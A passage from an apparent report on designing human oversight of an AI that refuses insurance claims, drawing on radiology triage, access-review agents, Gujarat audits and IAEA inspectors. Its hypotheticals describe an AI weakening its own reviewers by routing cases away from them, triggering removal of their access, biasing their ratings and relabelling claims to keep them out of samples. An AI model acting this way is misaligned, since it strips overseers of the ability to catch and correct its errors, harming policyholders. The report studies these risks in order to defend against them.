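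Aghion and Tirole find in their model that a firm may benefit from overloading its managers, since subordinates show more initiative when they expect less interference. They contrast this with monitoring, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, and more checking leads to better behaviour. Reviewing claims against a policy is mostly monitoring, so the insurer has little reason to want its reviewers overloaded.

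### What people do with too many cases

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of overloaded overseers. Twelve people with grading experience each had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by regrading every answer themselves. They soon found this unworkable, and all four workshop groups decided to check only some of the answers. Participants suggested looking at those with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worst, or at students who had just failed. Some favoured the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. A claims reviewer who did the same would check many claims for cracked windscreens and very few for storm damage.

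The participants said they felt bored, tired, frustrated and useless. Some felt so responsible for the grades that they would have finished the job in their free time. When Faas and colleagues asked them to design a better screen, two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because they did not want to slip back into grading. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Others added reminders to take a break or stop after a certain time.

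The researchers compared these ideas with the SMART model, a general theory in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. They drew up 12 points for designers of oversight screens, but acknowledge that supervisors also have to keep the workload manageable. A well-designed screen won't help a reviewer much if the AI sends her 250 cases a week. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers to recognise fatigue, but that won't help much either unless they are allowed to stop when they notice it.

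Rosters also determine whether overseers meet. Workshop participants wanted to talk to each other about strange answers, and one group designed a shared board for discussing them. At the insurer, a reviewer who sees one odd refusal of a storm claim may put it down to chance. If a colleague has seen another, they might suspect a pattern, but only if they compare notes. An AI that never gives them the same shift makes this less likely. Similarly, a badly timed absence can hold up a decision that needs a second person's approval.

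The workshops were small, and the researchers did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes anyone caught. The workshops are therefore better evidence of how overloaded people behave than of which remedies work.

### Small effects in the wrong place

The kitchen inspectors missed few, if any, additional critical violations when they were tired. This may be because the inspection forms list critical violations on the first page or tag them, so even a tired inspector knows where to look. Claim files don't mark wrongful refusals, so tired claim reviewers may miss more of them. An insurer might still reasonably consider a loss of 3% or 5% too small to worry about, but the kitchen finding may not support that view.

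The averages also come from schedules that took almost no account of where the violations were. Suppose that a fresh reviewer catches 80% of wrongful refusals, that a reviewer at the end of a long day catches 14% fewer, or about 69%, and that one case in ten is reviewed at the end of a long day. If the wrongful refusals are spread evenly, the overall catch rate is 79%, which is too small a loss to matter. If they are all reviewed at the end of long days, the rate is 69%, a loss ten times as large even though the reviewers are no more tired.

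This can happen without anyone intending it. In the 2017 data, kitchens where a visit was at risk of overrunning had averaged 3.1 violations at their previous inspection, compared with 2.3 for the others. Dirty kitchens probably take longer to inspect, so inspectors are more likely to be worried about time in them. At the insurer, an AI that keeps the queue short by assigning quick cases first will tend to leave the storm claims for the end of the day.

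## Access rights and routing: what overseers get to see

Even a rested reviewer with 25 minutes per case can check only the cases routed to her and the records her access rights let her open when she goes looking for them.

Suppose the insurer's policy excludes storm damage to felt roofs, and the AI wrongly refuses 20 of the week's 10,000 claims because it treats every flat roof as felt. If the reviewers can open every file but nobody sends them any, a reviewer who picks files at random will read nearly 500 on average before finding one of the 20, which would take all six reviewers a week. Her access becomes useful once she has a reason to check particular claims, such as a complaint from a homeowner with a metal roof.

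Now suppose the queue sends her one of the 20 refusals, but she can't open the surveyor's photographs. She reads the AI's summary, which lists the roof as felt. The refusal follows from the summary, so she upholds it. She was sent the right case but couldn't find the fault without the photographs.

### Software that grants and removes access

Companies use identity software to keep track of who can open what. They periodically hold access reviews, in which a manager or system owner confirms or removes each person's permissions. Microsoft offered a preview of an AI agent for these reviews in its identity product, Entra.

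Microsoft's documentation, *Access Review Agent*, describes an agent that looked for open reviews an administrator had marked for it and recommended approving or denying each person's access. A fixed scoring formula produced the recommendation, and a language model wrote the justification. A human made the final decision in a chat window. Microsoft promoted the agent as a way to avoid "sifting through raw data".

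The formula was based on whether a person had signed in, how closely they resembled others with the same access, whether they had recently changed jobs, and what earlier reviews had decided. For most employees, these are reasonable signs of unneeded access, but an overseer who still needs access can easily show the same signs. An auditor who opens the payment archive once a quarter may look inactive, and a lone claims reviewer among 40 surveyors may look like an outlier.

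Microsoft withdrew the preview in March 2026 after customer feedback and said it would use the lessons in its ordinary access reviews. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a log of edits to the company's manuals, records that Microsoft deleted the agent's pages on 1 April. The manuals kept a simpler rule that recommends denying access to anyone who hasn't signed in for 30 days.

A system's recommendation can take effect without human approval. ManageEngine's *How to manage permissions using access reviews in Microsoft Entra ID* lists four settings for reviews that nobody completes, one of which applies the system's recommendations.

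At the insurer, this could turn a routing decision into a loss of access. The AI stops sending storm claims to a reviewer, so she has no reason to open the photograph archive. After 30 days of inactivity, the rule triggers a recommendation to remove her access. Her manager is on holiday and doesn't respond, so the recommendation takes effect. When a storm claim next reaches her, she can no longer check it. A rule about who may change permissions would stop the AI from removing her access directly, but not from causing the inactivity that leads other software to remove it.

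Some products give an AI more authority than Microsoft's agent had. ConductorOne's *The AI-native identity security platform* advertises an agent that approves access requests under the customer's policies and certifies access it classifies as low-risk. In an example from Salesforce's *Smarter Access Governance*, software approves a request that fits an employee's role, while a request for financial records at an unusual time and place goes to a person.

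That is reasonable security, but an overseer who suspects a problem will often want records she doesn't normally use, perhaps late in the day. Passing her request to a human is probably the right design, if the human answers quickly. Both descriptions come from companies selling the software, so they show what customers can switch on but not how many do.

### Software that closes alerts

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can investigate. Microsoft says that in most organisations, more than 90% of the emails employees report as suspicious are false alarms. Its Security Alert Triage Agent examines these reports and some other kinds of alert as they arrive.

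According to Microsoft, the agent closes an alert without human approval if it judges the alert to be a false alarm. If it judges the threat to be real, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. The alerts it can handle include possible log tampering and possible disabling of security tools, which a misbehaving AI agent might itself set off.

The analysts keep their access. The agent records its reasons and tags each incident it has handled, and an analyst can open a closed alert and change the verdict. Microsoft tells customers to give the people who monitor the agent at least the same permissions as the agent. The insurer should copy this rule, since a reviewer who can see less than the AI can't tell whether it read the file correctly.

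But analysts have little reason to open closed alerts. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails in a month, of which 100 are real attacks, and the agent wrongly closes five of those and gets the rest right. The five are among 905 closed alerts. An analyst who opens 50 of them at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one of the missed attacks.

The agent's performance page shows daily activity, the average time to triage an alert and the computing capacity used. All three could stay the same while the number of wrongly closed alerts doubled.

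### When the AI decides whether to ask anyone

A triage agent at least leaves closed cases that someone could search. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the AI runs the whole task and consults a person only when it needs one, much as it might call a search engine.

The person first fills in a questionnaire about what she is good at, what she knows and what she may authorise. The AI then divides the task into small steps and decides whether it or the person should do each one. It calls her when a step needs judgement, creativity or physical action that it can't provide. It also calls her for information only she has, or for decisions that need human authorisation because of safety, privacy or ethics.

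Tang and colleagues tested the design on 32 people, half of whom planned trips while the other half outlined stories. Each person did one task with the AI in charge and a similar one while directing the AI themselves. Travel plans were 87% accurate with the AI in charge, up from 73% when people directed it. Independent raters also preferred the stories produced with the AI in charge, and the writers reported less mental effort.

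The researchers argue that people waste attention on coordination that an AI can do better, and their results support this for short, low-stakes tasks. They also write that calling a person a "tool" does not reduce her authority. But an overseer's authority is worth much less if she can use it only when the AI calls on her.

The insurer's AI has no reason to call anyone about the flat roofs, because it judges that it has the skill and information it needs, and a routine refusal requires no special authorisation. The design therefore works less well for gaps that the AI doesn't recognise, which is where oversight is most valuable. The experiment did not measure how often participants caught the AI's mistakes.

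Some participants felt "carried along" by the AI's guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding light checkpoints. The insurer could go further and decide in advance that a person must see certain cases, such as every refusal above $20,000, however confident the AI is.

### Waiting times in radiology

The best evidence on routing comes from hospitals, which record when a scan arrives and when a radiologist opens it or finishes the report. Radiologists have traditionally read scans in the order they arrive. Triage software checks scans for signs of urgent disease and moves suspicious ones to the front of the queue.

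*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) covers 8,723 head scans at a Chicago hospital that used software to flag suspected bleeding in the skull. Among outpatients, the average wait was 70 minutes for flagged scans and 674 minutes for unflagged ones. Flagging made no clear difference in the emergency department, where radiologists already worked quickly.

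The software caught 88.4% of the bleeds, and Ginat's accuracy figures imply that it missed more than 200. The study doesn't report waiting times for the missed bleeds separately. Outpatient scans with missed bleeds probably waited about as long as other unflagged ones, roughly 11 hours.

*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, by Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), examines the longest waits more closely. The researchers simulated about a million chest X-rays using arrival and reporting times from a Hamburg hospital. The table shows how long patients with a collapsed lung waited for a report.

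| Order of reading | Average wait (minutes) | Longest wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| By arrival | 80.1 | 890 |
| AI puts urgent cases first | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| Same, with the AI set to miss fewer cases | 36.7 | 1,293 |
| AI puts urgent cases first, with a limit on waiting | 38.5 | 979 |

The AI more than halved the average wait, but the longest wait grew because some of the collapsed lungs it missed went to the back of the queue. Making it more sensitive cut the share of collapsed lungs it missed from 18% to 5% but did not shorten the longest wait. This also raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%, which probably put more X-rays ahead of a missed case.

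The limit on waiting worked better. It moved an X-ray to the front after a set time, whatever the AI had found, and added only three minutes to the average. Each figure for the longest wait comes from one extreme case in 11,000 simulated days, so it is more useful for showing how long waits arise than for estimating the risk.

Patients can also lose out when the software makes no mistake. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modelled brain scans at the US Food and Drug Administration. They found that triage software shortened waits for the conditions it was looking for but could substantially delay other urgent conditions. At the insurer, review of a fault that nobody has told the AI to look for could be delayed in the same way.

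The order of the queue seems to matter much more than notifications. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered the queue cut turnaround times by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed notifications.

People may not notice when software reorders their work. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes a study in which the median time to report non-urgent scans flagged by the AI fell from 512 minutes to 19. The radiologists did not know that the software had changed the order of their scans. The change was good for those patients, but an overseer could be equally unaware of a queue that keeps her from seeing faults.

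Reordering has less effect when the queue is short. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) studied scans for blood clots in the lungs. After a hospital introduced triage software, the average turnaround for patients with clots fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays, when fewer scans arrived, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be chance.

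### When a person reads the AI's misses

The largest of these studies is a randomised trial by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts, which switched AI prioritisation on or off at random each day. Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 to 34 hours. But patients still waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan, and the time to a cancer diagnosis did not clearly change. The hospitals may have lacked the capacity to act on the earlier reports.

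The trial also followed the patients whose cancers the AI missed. Doctors eventually diagnosed 558 lung cancers.

| First reading of the X-ray | Cancers | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| AI and radiologist both found it abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Only the radiologist found it abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Only the AI found it abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Both found it normal | 33 | 177 |

The AI classed 55 of these X-rays as normal, and radiologists disagreed on 22 (40%). Those 22 patients were diagnosed nearly as fast as patients whose X-rays both the AI and the radiologists had found abnormal. The radiologists' readings therefore made up for a good part of what the AI missed.

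Radiologists did much better on the X-rays that the AI had found abnormal, catching 89%. The X-rays where the AI missed cancer were probably harder for people too, and some may have shown no visible cancer at the time. The AI was available throughout the trial, so the two readings may not have been fully independent.

A radiologist eventually read all these patients' X-rays, so those whose scans the AI missed may have waited longer but still got a human review. Most of the insurer's customers lack this protection, because a claim that stays out of the queue may never be reviewed by a person.

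Even when a person does look, the AI's label may affect how closely they look. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported on 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. Four weeks later they reported on the same X-rays again, using an AI-sorted list and AI-drafted reports. The median time from the start of a session to a finished report on a critical X-ray fell from 563 minutes to 19.

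For X-rays that the AI classed as normal, the median time spent on each report fell from two minutes to 12 seconds. The drafting tool accounts for some of this drop, since a normal report needs few changes. The radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases but added one in only 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues reasonably see the removals as evidence of active checking. But only additions show what the AI missed, and the study did not assess accuracy, so the low rate of additions could mean either that the AI missed little or that the radiologists did not look for long.

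### How many cases to choose at random

Software can be very good at picking out the riskiest cases. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* reports a simulation with 848 stomach biopsies from Wales. The routine backlog, where median waits reached 26 working days at one site, contained six cancers. The AI moved all six to the front, but it also raised 23 false cancer alerts across the whole set. A random sample of 50 of the 848 biopsies would have included, on average, fewer than one of those six cancers.

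The insurer would be foolish to give up this kind of selection for errors that it already understands. The flat roofs are different because nobody knows about the fault. If the company picks its 500 review cases at random, each of the 20 faulty claims has a 95% chance of being left out. The chance that the reviewers see none of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A random sample of 500 therefore misses the fault in about 36% of weeks, while a queue that leaves out claims of that type misses it every week, however many cases the reviewers read.

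The company doesn't have to choose between the two methods. It could select 400 cases by risk and draw the other 100 at random from all 10,000. If the fault continues at 20 claims a week, the chance of drawing at least one within 12 weeks is

1 − 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.91

The next table gives the chance for other sample sizes.

| Random cases per week | Within 1 week | Within 4 weeks | Within 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
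| 50 | 10% | 33% | 70% |
| 100 | 18% | 55% | 91% |
| 200 | 33% | 80% | 99% |
| 500 | 64% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The reviewer also has to recognise the fault in a claim she draws. If she catches 80% of the faulty claims she sees, the 91% chance falls to about 85%. If she is overloaded and catches 20%, it falls to about 38%. Planted errors can show which figure is closer to the truth. She might also dismiss a single odd refusal as bad luck, and the chance of drawing two or more in the 12 weeks is only about 69%.

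Reviewing random cases means catching fewer wrongful refusals. Suppose that selection by risk finds ten per 100 cases and random selection finds one. Switching 100 cases a week to random selection would then miss about nine wrongful refusals that reviewers would otherwise have caught, or fewer if the company drops the cases that ranked lowest for risk. That is a real loss for policyholders, and a company with a few well-understood faults might reasonably draw fewer than 100 random cases.

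Reviewing random cases also helps the insurer learn how often its AI is wrong. If reviewers recognise 12 wrongful refusals among 1,200 random cases, the insurer can estimate that about 1% of all decisions are wrongful refusals, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5% to 1.7%. It can't get this estimate from the cases selected by risk alone, because their error rate depends on how the AI chose them.

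The right sample size depends on how much harm a hidden fault could do before someone finds it. An insurer that mostly refuses small claims might accept taking 12 weeks to find one. A hospital using the same method to look for missed bleeds would have to find faults sooner, so it would need a much larger sample or a human reading of every scan.

The random sample also has to come from a list of every claim the company received, and the AI should have no part in making or editing that list. If the AI records the flat-roof claims as "withdrawn by customer" and the company samples only approvals and refusals, even a random sample will never include them. Reviewers would also need the photographs as well as the summary.

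## Choosing, rewarding and removing inspectors

A reviewer who has enough time, the right cases and every photograph may still approve a wrongful refusal because overturning it could mean losing her choice of shifts or, after enough low scores, her job. The best measurements of this pressure come from an industry in which companies hired their own inspectors.

### Auditors who work for the plants they audit

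In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced environmental audits because government inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, a plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

The system had some safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

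In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules for two years, while the rest kept the old system. The new rules had four parts, and the right-hand column below suggests how the insurer could copy them.

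| Part | In Gujarat | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot | The company matches reviewers to cases by lot |
| Central pay | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | Pay and shifts don't depend on the AI's scores |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced | A second reviewer rereads one case in five |
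| Accuracy bonus (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Reviewers earn more if back-checks confirm their decisions |

The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the second year, they also rechecked some plants under the old system, which showed how honestly auditors reported there.

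Under the old system, 29% of audit reports falsely showed a reading within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for particles from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it, but the back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely high readings at plants under the old rules, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

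The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst polluters, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement. Without this evidence, the insurer might respond to missed errors by looking for more honest reviewers and leave the AI's scoring formula unchanged.

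The researchers introduced the parts as a package, so they cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central pay, back-checks and bonuses. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket the higher fee, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. An insurer that copied only one part couldn't expect the same result.

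Simply inspecting more often may achieve less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a second report by the same researchers, describes a separate test that roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four per plant each year. In the preliminary results, the regulator cited more violations, but pollution did not clearly fall. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and a penalty.

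The insurer would also learn less from back-checks than the regulator did. More than 40% of readings at plants under the old system broke the limits, so a back-check had a good chance of exposing a false report. Only 1% of the insurer's decisions are wrongful refusals. If a second reviewer rereads 100 of the 500 randomly chosen cases each week, those 100 will include one wrongful refusal on average. If the first reviewers catch 80% of wrongful refusals, the second reviewer will find one they missed about every five weeks. That is far too few to score six people fairly, so the insurer would also need seeded faults, which are known errors planted among the real cases.

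### What an honest report has to be worth

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) offers a way to think about the auditors' choice. In its model, an agent does the work, a supervisor watches the agent, and a principal relies on the supervisor's reports. *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (Wu, 2010) explains that the principal may be an owner, a buyer or, more generally, anyone the agent's activity affects. At the insurer, the AI is the agent, the reviewer is the supervisor, and the principal is the company or, arguably, its policyholders.

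Tirole's central point is that coalitions within an organisation can greatly reduce both supervisory effort and communication. A much simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose the supervisor has found evidence against the agent. Reporting it is worth r to her, including any reward and the satisfaction of doing her job properly. If she keeps quiet, the agent can grant her a benefit worth b. She reports the evidence if

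r > b

Back-checks add a risk to keeping quiet. If a back-check exposes her with probability p, and exposure costs her F, she reports if

r + pF > b

The principal can make honesty more worthwhile for inspectors or stop the agent from controlling what they gain by being lenient. In Gujarat, that gain was mostly the prospect of future fees from plants that valued leniency. Assigning inspectors randomly and paying them centrally removed much of it, although a plant could still offer a bribe. Back-checks and bonuses made honesty more worthwhile.

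At the insurer, the benefit could be a better shift. Suppose the AI lets the reviewers with the highest weekly scores choose their shifts first, and one reviewer with young children values first choice at $60 a week. Overturning a refusal slows her down. If each overturned refusal raises her chance of losing first choice by 25 percentage points, then keeping quiet is worth

b = 0.25 × $60 = $15

A $20 reward for each justified overturn would outweigh this, even for a reviewer with no professional pride. A second person would have to confirm each overturn, because otherwise reviewers could earn money by overturning sound decisions. At four confirmed overturns a week, the rewards would cost the company only $80 a week. The company could instead recheck one case in five and penalise reviewers for missed errors, but without a reward, each penalty would have to exceed $75.

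Now suppose the AI's ratings also influence dismissals. Losing her job would cost the reviewer $25,000, and each overturn raises her chance of dismissal by 0.2 percentage points. This adds $50 to b, bringing it to $65, so the $20 reward is too small. To keep rewards high enough, the company would have to identify every benefit the AI can influence, estimate what each is worth to each reviewer, and repeat the exercise whenever the scoring formula changes. Having a person handle shifts and ratings is usually simpler, though someone then has to spend time on the roster.

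A reviewer can also avoid finding the evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a deal to misreport what supervision has found from a deal to stop supervising. The $20 reward works fairly well against misreporting but badly against a failure to supervise. In a random sample, only one case in 100 is a wrongful refusal, so a reviewer who spends ten extra minutes reading a case carefully can expect to earn at most 20 cents for it.

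Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore deals to stop supervising if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Checking that an invoice matches a payment might qualify. Checking storm claims takes a long time and usually turns up nothing, so the insurer has more reason to worry about such deals.

### Removing inspectors by the rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors do not depend for their pay on the countries they inspect, but those countries have a say in which inspectors are sent.

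Iran's safeguards agreement, *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974), requires Iran's consent to each inspector. Iran can also object to an inspector at any later time, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the IAEA's director general can refer the matter to its Board of Governors.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several IAEA inspectors with unusual knowledge of uranium enrichment, which can produce material for reactors or bombs. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that, including another recent withdrawal, Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He acknowledged that Iran's agreement with the agency "formally permitted" the step but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented. A diplomat quoted by Dawn,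 a Pakistani newspaper, said that Iran had excluded every French and German member of the team, which already had no American or British members.

Iran disputed that removing the inspectors did harm. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that 127 inspectors remained approved and that those removed had not visited for several years, according to Iran Daily's *IAEA inspectors expelled over their countries' hostile stances*. He also accused the inspectors of having "politically oriented agendas", according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

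The timing suggests that politics played a part on Iran's side as well. World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations* notes that Britain, France and Germany had announced two days earlier that they would keep certain nuclear-related restrictions on Iran. In their *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2023), the three countries and the United States accused Iran of "deliberately hampering" the agency's work.

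The two sides' figures are compatible, because Iran could have had 127 approved inspectors left while the IAEA lost a third of a much smaller group of experts. At the insurer, an AI could likewise move the only storm specialist to motor claims and truthfully report that the company still has six reviewers. A manager who looks only at the headcount would not notice the loss of storm expertise.

It is less certain how much the withdrawals weakened inspections. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) states that they "directly and seriously" affected the agency's work, especially at the enrichment plants, but it gives no count of missed or poorer checks. The IAEA is also a party to the dispute. Still, losing enrichment specialists very likely affected inspections of enrichment plants, unless those specialists really had stopped visiting.

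Iran refused in June 2024 to reverse its decision, but in November it agreed to consider accepting four more experienced inspectors. The Board of Governors then passed a resolution on Iran. The IAEA (2025) reports that in December Iran rejected all four, saying that developments before the Board's session had compromised joint efforts. Iran had made its approval of inspectors depend on its relations with the agency. An inspectorate in that position may have to choose between criticising a country and keeping its best inspectors there.

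A small mistake can also become grounds for removing an inspector. In May 2025 two inspectors took pages of a facility document to Vienna when they should have left them at the site. The IAEA returned the pages and said they contained nothing that compromised security. Iran later objected to both inspectors, a decision that the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls unjustified.

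By then most inspections had stopped for other reasons. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for safety, and Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by November 2026. In the previous quarter, they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. None of this shows how much harm the 2023 withdrawals did.

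A country may have good reasons for wanting a veto over inspectors, such as a fear of spying, and might not accept inspections without one. The insurer's AI has no comparable reason for a veto. If it notices that a reviewer is careless, it can report this to a manager, much as Luna recommended dismissing a shop worker and Andon Labs' staff reviewed the recommendation.

### A lottery with limits

The safest way to stop an AI choosing its reviewers is to assign every case completely at random, but this wastes expertise. With six reviewers, the storm specialist would see only about one in six storm claims. Scientific conferences face a similar problem and have a possible compromise.

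Large conferences usually match papers to reviewers with software. It scores how well each reviewer fits each paper, partly based on which papers the reviewer has asked to see, and picks the assignment with the highest total score. A dishonest reviewer can use these requests to get a friend's paper and praise it, or a rival's paper and reject it.

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, limit the chance of any particular match. Let S be the match score for a reviewer and a paper, and F the probability that the reviewer gets that paper. The software chooses the probabilities that maximise the expected total score, which is

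the sum of S × F over all pairs

while keeping every F at or below a limit Q. Each paper must also get the required number of reviewers, and no reviewer may get too many papers. The software then draws an actual assignment by lot, using those probabilities. The organisers choose Q and can set a lower limit for pairs that worry them, such as a reviewer and an author who have worked together.

Suppose the insurer has one storm claim and one motor claim to assign to two reviewers, one each. The match scores are as follows.

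| | Storm claim | Motor claim |
|---|---|---|
| Storm specialist | 9 | 6 |
| Motor specialist | 3 | 8 |

Giving each specialist her own kind of claim scores 9 + 8 = 17, and swapping them scores 6 + 3 = 9. Ordinary software would always choose the first option. With Q at 0.7, the software would choose it 70% of the time, and the expected score would be

0.7 × 17 + 0.3 × 9 = 14.6

or 86% of the best possible score.

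Suppose the AI changes the storm specialist's score for storm claims from 9 to 0 because she hasn't handled one recently. The first option now appears to score only 8, so ordinary software would always give the storm claim to the motor specialist. With the limit, the storm specialist would still get it 30% of the time.

The loss was smaller in a test with realistic data. Jecmen and colleagues reconstructed match scores for 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers from a 2018 AI conference. With Q at 0.5, their method's total score was 9.2% below the best possible. The loss could be larger at a company with six reviewers, because it has fewer people who match nearly as well as the best one.

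The researchers also simulated a dishonest reviewer. Under ordinary matching, the reviewer who was eighth-best match for a paper was never assigned it when honest, but could guarantee the assignment by asking for that paper and turning down all the others. With the limit, no reviewer had more than a 50% chance of getting the paper. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can measure how much cheating the method would prevent at a real conference, because nobody knows who is cheating. They also measured match scores, not the quality of the reviews.

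The insurer has a somewhat different problem. Jecmen and colleagues want to stop a bad reviewer from getting a paper, whereas the insurer mainly needs to stop its AI from keeping a case away from a good one. A limit on the highest probability does this only if it is tight. If each case goes to one of n reviewers, the others can together take at most (n − 1)Q of the probability, so each reviewer's chance of getting a case is at least

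1 − (n − 1)Q

With two reviewers and Q at 0.7, the guaranteed minimum is 30%, as in the example. With six reviewers and Q at 0.5, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guaranteed minimum. An AI that scored the storm specialist at zero could keep every storm claim from her. Guaranteeing her a 10% chance of getting a claim would require lowering Q to 0.18, which would also limit her to an 18% chance, even for a claim that suits her perfectly.

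A direct minimum would work better. If every reviewer has at least a 10% chance of getting each case, the best match can still have up to a 50% chance. Suppose the AI has wrongly given the storm specialist the lowest possible score and 20 wrongful refusals of storm claims enter the queue over several months. If the draws are independent, the chance that she gets at least one of them is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

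The lottery has to run outside the AI's control, within limits that people have set. It can't protect a reviewer after the draw. If the storm specialist gets the claim but expects a lower rating for overturning it, they still have a reason to let it stand.

### If the AI has no interest in the result

Someone could reasonably object that the insurer can learn very little from evidence about plants and states. The owners of a polluting plant want to avoid the cost of cleaning up, and Iran has disputes with the governments that press for inspections, but the insurer's AI may not want anything from its reviewers.

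In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms reported differently depending on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. A formula that marks down reviewers for being slow or critical gives them a similar incentive to be lenient with the AI, even if its programmer only wanted to shorten the queue.

The formula can weaken oversight even if no reviewer changes how they work in response to it. Suppose three of the six reviewers are careful and catch 80% of wrongful refusals, while the other three work faster and catch 40%. If they share the cases equally, the team catches 60%. Each quarter, the company replaces the reviewer with the lowest score for cases per hour. That will be a careful reviewer as long as any are left, and each replacement is equally likely to be careful or fast. After a year, the team will catch about 48% on average, even though nobody wanted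 weaker oversight.

The effect may not be as large as it was in Gujarat, because a strict auditor there could lose a client, while a salaried reviewer might lose only a preferred shift. Reviewers also won't be influenced unless they notice that overturning decisions lowers their scores. Some will do the right thing even then, as the more conscientious graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops suggest.

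A fixed formula is also easier to correct than a plant that wants a lenient auditor, because the plant can look for a way around each new rule. The insurer would lose this advantage if it trained the AI to keep the number of overturned decisions low. The AI could then learn to favour lenient reviewers, who would overturn fewer of its decisions even if those decisions were no better.

The AI may also have more control over its reviewers than a plant or a state has over its inspectors. A plant in Gujarat could choose its auditor but not the auditor's other clients. Iran could reject an inspector, but the IAEA chose whom to propose next. If the insurer's AI moves the storm specialist to motor claims, it also decides who takes over her storm claims.

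## Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may control both an action and the check on that action. In a well-run shop, for example, the person who works the till doesn't also count the takings. If she did both, she could pocket $20 and write down a lower total, and any honest mistakes would probably go unnoticed too.

The insurer's AI breaks this rule because it controls the six people who check its decisions. The duties appear separate because the AI never reviews its own decisions.

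### From bookkeeping to computing

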